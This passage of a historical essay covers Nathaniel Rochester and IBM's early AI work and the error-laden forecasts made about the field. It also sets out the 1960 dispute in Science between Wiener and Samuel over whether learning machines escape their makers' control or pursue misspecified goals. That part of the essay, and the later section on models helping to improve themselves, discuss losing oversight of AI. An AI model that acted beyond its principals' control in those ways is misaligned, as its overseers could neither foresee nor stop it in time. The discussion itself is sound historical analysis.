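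Rochester was a visiting professor at MIT in 1958 and 1959. The National Research Council writes that he "unquestionably" helped McCarthy with LISP, though it gives no details, and that he apparently supported the creation of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Project. He also wrote one of the project's early memos on LISP, though the language's central ideas were McCarthy's.

Rochester had less to do with IBM's game-playing programs. Arthur Samuel had been working on checkers since before the workshop. Burck (1964) explains in *Will the computer outwit man?* that Samuel's program looked ahead at possible moves and replies, remembered past positions and their outcomes, and improved how it judged positions. It soon beat Samuel regularly, but in 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four of his correspondence games against it. Alex Bernstein's chess program, which ran on the 704 in 1957,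 considered seven plausible moves at each turn and looked four half-moves ahead, which produced about 2,400 final positions. It played like a passable beginner. Rochester had led the work on the machines' architecture, but neither Solomonoff nor Burck credits him with any part in designing the two programs.

### Why IBM drew back

The best evidence for IBM's retreat is a brief statement by the National Research Council that an internal IBM report from about 1960 took a strong position against broad support for AI. IBM's verdict is therefore fairly well attested, but the reasoning behind it is not, because the Council does not give the report's reasons. The Council also says that its chapter draws mostly on published accounts and interviews and little on primary records.

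The usual explanations for IBM's retreat come from recollections. McCorduck interviewed many of the field's founders for her 1979 book *Machines Who Think*. She and later writers describe shareholders who asked why IBM was spending money on games, and customers who feared that thinking machines would replace them. In these accounts, IBM's sales staff reassured the customers that computers do only what people tell them to do.

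This is plausible, since IBM sold computers to managers and had no AI product to justify worrying them. But there is also anecdotal evidence against it. McCarthy and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum wrote that IBM's head, Thomas Watson Sr., predicted that Samuel's upcoming demonstration of his checkers program would raise IBM's share price by 15 points, and that it did. Ada Lovelace had made a remark similar to IBM's reassuring slogan in 1843, about Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine.

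*Old Hephaestus Had A Bot, A.I.A.I.O* (Rozek, 2014) gives a more dramatic version that links the retreat directly to Dartmouth. In this version, the participants announced that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Rochester brought the news back to IBM, frightened customers stopped ordering the 701, and the company announced that it was suspending AI research.

The dates rule this out. IBM announced the 704 in May 1954 and installed the last 701 in early 1955, more than a year before the workshop, so customers could hardly have cancelled orders for the 701 in late 1956. They did not lose interest in its successor either, since IBM built more than 120 of the 704 and 19 of the 701. Herbert Simon did not publish the prediction about any work a man can do until 1965. IBM did not suspend the research, and it published papers on the geometry machine and on checkers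 in its own journal in 1958 and 1959.

Some customers may still have worried about other machines, but Rozek offers no sales figures or documents. Cost and poor sales prospects are another possible explanation, though I know of no direct evidence for that either. By 1960 IBM had a great deal of ordinary computer development to pay for, and a program that proved school theorems was a long way from anything it could sell. A manager could have argued against broad support on those grounds even if no customers were frightened.

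IBM dropped the broad programme that Rochester's group might have become, but some individual projects survived. Work on checkers and chess continued, and in 1964 Samuel was a consultant to IBM's director of research. In the early 1960s an IBM engineer, William Dersch, built Shoebox, a device that recognised 16 spoken words.

### Rochester's later career

IBM made Rochester director of experimental machine research in 1959, according to the IEEE Computer Society. In 1961 he moved to the Data Systems Division, where he started a group that designed IBM's first two time-sharing systems, which switched rapidly among several users so that each could work at a terminal as if no one else were using the computer. The group also produced the first design of PL/I, a programming language for both scientific and business work. IBM named him an IBM Fellow, its highest technical rank, in 1967.

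Rochester had moved from originality and neuron nets to programming languages and access to computers. According to the 1981 biography that Modha reprints, he worked on a portable personal computer, was a visiting scientist at MIT, and served on government panels on air defence, antisubmarine warfare, cryptanalysis and air traffic control. He stayed with IBM until 1992 and died on 8 June 2001.

Rochester does not appear to have publicly warned about the effects of thinking machines or reassured people about them. His 1955 talk is about how to test a theory of the brain, and his Dartmouth essay is about how to make a machine original. Neither discusses what would happen to people's jobs or whether such machines might be dangerous. He may have held views on these questions that he never published, so his silence is not evidence that he thought AI was safe.

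### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Others did argue about the dangers, and their dispute centred on one of IBM's own programs. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science* in May 1960. Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He argued that machines were already overcoming some of their designers' limitations, which could make them both effective and dangerous.

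Wiener's example was checkers. A learning machine can review the games it has played and give more weight to the factors that went with winning, such as the number of pieces or their mobility. After 10 to 20 hours of this, he wrote, such machines could clearly beat the people who had programmed them, and had therefore escaped from their makers' completely effective control.

Speed made this worse, because even if people can in principle understand everything a machine does, they may do so only after it has finished. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, however good the brakes are. Wiener also worried about machines that pursue exactly the goal they are given. If a bottle factory's program aims only for maximum output, the owner may go bankrupt from a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games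 might sacrifice the country to win on points if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted.

Wiener was more careful about dates. He declined to predict when programs would play master-level chess because he was not a chess expert. Some of his friends expected it in 10 to 25 years, and they were proved right near the end of that range, when the program Belle earned a master's rating in the United States in 1983.

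Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In excerpts from Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He argues that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

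Samuel told Burck in 1964 that he expected programs to change their own rules, write programs for other machines and even design more powerful machines. But he thought people would stay in control, because they would first have to show a machine how to do each of these things, which required understanding more than the machine did. He thought only a machine as complex as the brain might act independently, and that building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

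Burck supported him with an estimate that a copy of the brain would cost more than a billion billion dollars, at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. The arithmetic is badly wrong, since the article's figures of 10 billion cells and an average of 100 connections each give a total of about $10.5 billion. The error does not affect Samuel's main point, which was that nobody knew how the brain was connected.

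Samuel was right that losing to a program at checkers is not the same as losing control of it, since he could stop the game whenever he liked. Wiener moved too quickly from the first to the second. He also invited a reply about whether machines have wills by comparing them to clever slaves and recalling the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would dominate mankind. But the bottle factory has no will and follows its program exactly, and its owner still goes bankrupt. Samuel's argument establishes that people are responsible for what a machine does, but not that they can foresee it or stop it in time. Samuel himself had not chosen the weights his program settled on, although he had chosen the rule that produced them.

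Samuel did not change his mind. Seventeen years after Wiener's death, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with the dangers of automation "almost paranoid" and his fears largely unjustified. He preferred a 1952 paper in which Wiener saw no great harm in computers. But Samuel also wrote that Wiener had been calm then partly because he believed computers would always be severely limited, and that later developments had proved this belief wrong.

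## How the proposal became a case of failed forecasting, and how it looks in 2026

### The bolder forecasts came later

The most famous failed forecasts from AI's early years, none of which are in the Dartmouth proposal, include several that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made in a 1958 paper. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, almost three decades late. The theorem forecast is harder to date because it required a computer to discover the theorem as well as prove it. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but a person had come up with the conjecture.

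Simon went further in 1965, writing that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

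Some writers move these forecasts back to 1956, as in Rozek's story of IBM's frightened customers. The Dartmouth proposal gave no date for a machine as intelligent as a person, and Newell and Simon did not sign it. The confusion is understandable, because Minsky did sign it, and Newell and Simon attended the workshop. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed early AI forecasts for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2016, placed the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. He also concluded that the best-known predictions make the hype look greater than it was.

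### The 2014 case study

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh made the proposal the first of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). They warned that, in hindsight, people tend to think an outcome was almost inevitable and that anyone at the time should have seen it coming. So they tried to judge the proposal by what its signatories could have known in 1955.

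Armstrong and colleagues classified the proposal as a plan, meaning a claim that carrying out a given programme will achieve its goal. It rested mainly on expert judgement. They also detected an implicit outside view, which is a prediction based on how similar cases turned out. The four proposers had repeatedly taken complicated problems, built simple models of them and improved the models until they worked, and intelligence looked like another such problem. Armstrong and colleagues admit that this reconstruction is subjective.

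The weak point is the choice of similar cases. In 1955 computers were already doing long calculations that few people could manage, and there was little reason to suspect that ordinary English would be much harder for them. Researchers only later recognised that seeing and moving, which people find easy, can take far more computation than formal reasoning, an observation now called Moravec's paradox.

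Armstrong and colleagues thought the proposal itself was careful. Its signatories divided intelligence into separate problems, recognised that exhaustive search is inefficient, and pointed to earlier work that had succeeded. They also had direct experience of what computers could and could not do, and were as close to experts as anyone was on a machine that did not yet exist.

There were still grounds for doubt in 1955. Philosophers had long noted how subtle the mind is, so the early formal models might have succeeded only on the easy parts. The 701 also had very little memory, so anyone who expected such a computer to think had to assume that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary. The study's main criticism is that the proposal should have expressed more uncertainty about which parts would be hard.

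In a much harsher verdict, Armstrong and colleagues call the predictions "very wrong", because all the tasks turned out much harder than the proposers had claimed and nobody had completed them by 2014. They attribute the error to human concepts that seem simple but are enormously complex. One of their examples is "culture", which Rochester's essay gives as the source of methods for familiar problems. Readers know roughly what this means, but a programmer would have had to specify all of it.

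The study contrasts the four with Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, who compared the field to alchemy in 1965. Dreyfus saw a pattern of early success, grand claims and unexpected difficulty, and he expected it to continue. Armstrong and colleagues say the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable than Dreyfus by any reasonable standard, but he was more reliable than they were. Somewhat generously, they also credit him with predicting that decent chess programs were a long way off, though MIT's Mac Hack program beat him in 1967.

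The study also summarises a database of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter assembled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Of these, 95 gave a timeline. The predicted dates up to 2100 had a standard deviation of 26 years and showed no sign of converging. Over a third fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The dates are so spread out that many must be badly wrong, whenever AI arrives.

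Armstrong and colleagues also reported that expert and non-expert predictions had nearly the same spread, at 26 and 27 years. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, traced this similarity to a spreadsheet error and reported that Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Even without the error, the database's timelines are weak evidence about the proposal, because it gave no date for human-level AI.

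### What the proposal predicted

"Very wrong" fits Simon's forecasts better than it fits the proposal. The four expected a significant advance on at least one of their problems in a summer. That could have been true even if all the problems were still unsolved in 2014.

Even so, the plan did badly. The most impressive result at the workshop was the Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon brought with them. Minsky's hour of work on geometry led to Gelernter's program, which a generous judge might count as a significant advance, but the program did not prove a theorem until 1959.

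The proposers could reply that nobody had carried out their plan, which assumed a group working together for a summer, because most participants stayed only briefly. That reply is fair if the proposal was a conditional prediction, but weak if it was a project estimate, since getting people to turn up is part of the project. A commenter on *AI prediction case study 1*, a forum version of the study, argued that the proposal belongs with project estimates because it gave a scope, a staff and a schedule. The commenter suggested comparing it with other ambitious projects, such as the failed Fifth Generation Computer Systems project.

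The proposal's clearest factual claim was that programming was the main obstacle to simulating the higher functions of the brain, though the four conceded that existing computers might also be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of them.

There is strong numerical evidence against this. The 701 did about 16,000 additions a second. In 1997 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that simulating human behaviour would take about 100 trillion instructions a second, or roughly six billion times as many. The methods that eventually worked also need a great deal of memory. Today's leading language models, which are neuron nets trained to predict text, have many billions of connection strengths, while the 701 could have held 2,048 at one word each.

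But a faster computer would not have rescued the programs of 1955. Rochester's first nets failed because Hebb's rule had no inhibition, and if Milner was right, they would have failed at any size. No one had a good general method for training a net with several layers, either. Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language about every eight months since 2012. They also found that growth in computation had contributed even more to progress. The four were right that programming was a serious obstacle, but probably wrong to rank it above hardware.

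People also got past the programming obstacle in a way the proposal did not anticipate. Its founding conjecture called for a precise description of every feature of intelligence, but nobody has written such a description of English. Instead, programmers wrote a procedure for adjusting the connection strengths in neural nets, and the nets learned the language from enormous amounts of text. A trained net is a precise description of a sort, but no person wrote it and nobody can fully read it. Armstrong and colleagues were therefore right about how much complexity lies behind words, though programmers did not have to describe that complexity themselves.

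### The four aims today

Of the proposal's aims, language is the one on which most has changed since 2014. Language models now converse, translate and follow loosely worded instructions, although Dreyfus had thought that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language. SimpleBench, a test of over 200 multiple-choice questions, includes trick questions designed to expose the models' weaknesses. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scored 81.9%. The human sample is small, but the gap the test was built to show has more or less gone, and the test's makers have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model.

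Another aim of the proposal was for machines to form concepts, including from what they sense. Current models can do this, but unreliably. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

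The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, so these figures don't measure everyday performance. The failures still fit Moravec's paradox well.

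Machines have also begun to help improve themselves, though people still direct the work. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, based on ratings by its own models, that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the research. In a smaller but clearer case, Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, the language model AlphaEvolve runs on, cutting Gemini's training time by 1%.

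The remaining aim was to solve problems then reserved for humans, and the most striking success is on a problem that Armstrong and colleagues had used as an example. They distinguished "grind", where hard work and resources will predictably reach a goal, from "insight", which requires an unexpected idea. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but insight is much harder to predict. To illustrate this, Armstrong and colleagues asked how anyone could forecast when the Riemann hypothesis would be solved.

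Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from a known approximation. Mathematicians usually state it as the claim that the zeta function's infinitely many "non-trivial" zeros all lie on one line. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had failed to prove this, but in the attempt had raised the known minimum proportion of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved.

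Three months later, on 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved it. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that reviewers confirmed it proves the right statement and that several checking programs accepted it. There is no version that people can read. Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026).

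It was also the second such result in three months. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that in September an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Both problems are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

Armstrong and colleagues were right that nobody could predict when the proof would come. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to which forecasters still expected a proof in 2035 a week before it appeared. Their date was too late, the opposite of Simon's error.

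### Rochester's question about originality

The Riemann hypothesis fits Rochester's description of a problem that calls for originality, since every method people had tried in 167 years had failed. It is less clear how much of the originality was Claude's. By Alpöge's account, which MoveTheNeedle.news summarises, he started the search in a simpler setting and steered it towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Until someone extracts a readable proof, it will be hard to tell whether this suggestion was a bizarre deviation of the kind Rochester meant or a clever combination of known methods.

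Models look much less original in ordinary research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested them on work done at Epoch AI, where all three authors work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The two best models scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including two newer ones, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. This is similar to Rochester's complaint about machines that slavishly follow their rules.

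A likely reason for the contrast is that software can check mathematical proofs, but there is no comparable check for whether a research plan is interesting. Lean rejects a false step at once, so a model can try thousands of ideas and keep the few that pass, much as Gelernter's program used its figure to discard false subgoals.

AlphaEvolve is an example of a machine that combines random variation with a way to select. The user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores results. AlphaEvolve gives a language model some of the better programs found so far and prompts it for changes. The model draws its answers at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce many different changes. AlphaEvolve then runs and scores each new program and keeps the promising ones as starting points for the next round.

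One of its problems was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best known total had been 2.634, and AlphaEvolve reached 2.635.

This is very close to the guided randomness that Rochester wanted. The language model has learned from a huge amount of human writing which changes tend to be sensible, so its suggestions are something like hunches, and scoring them filters out the many that are wrong. The idea of evolving programs by variation and selection also owes a lot to the genetic algorithms of John Holland, Rochester's collaborator on the neuron-net simulations.

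The results so far are useful but modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results with a few months' work. He also found that the system did better when the instructions included encouragement such as "You can do this", but did not know why.

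AlphaEvolve needs a score that rises as an answer gets better. A slightly better arrangement of circles gets a slightly higher score, so the system can improve step by step. On the long-unsolved problems that interested Rochester most, a failed attempt may not show whether it was close. AlphaEvolve therefore works best as an answer to his question for problems that need only small departures from what people already know.

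### Forecasters who expected too little

Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake from Simon's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Mostly, only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly.

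Progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium problems. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also expected models to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, but they reached 94% by September.

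Forecasters did better over shorter periods. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The clear misses were underestimates. For simple tasks on a computer, forecasters expected 60% and models reached 72.6%. The largest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and models reached 82%.

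A forecaster who had taken the Dartmouth proposal as a reason to expect delays would have done even worse over these months. But Todd and most other forecasters have so far been right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026.
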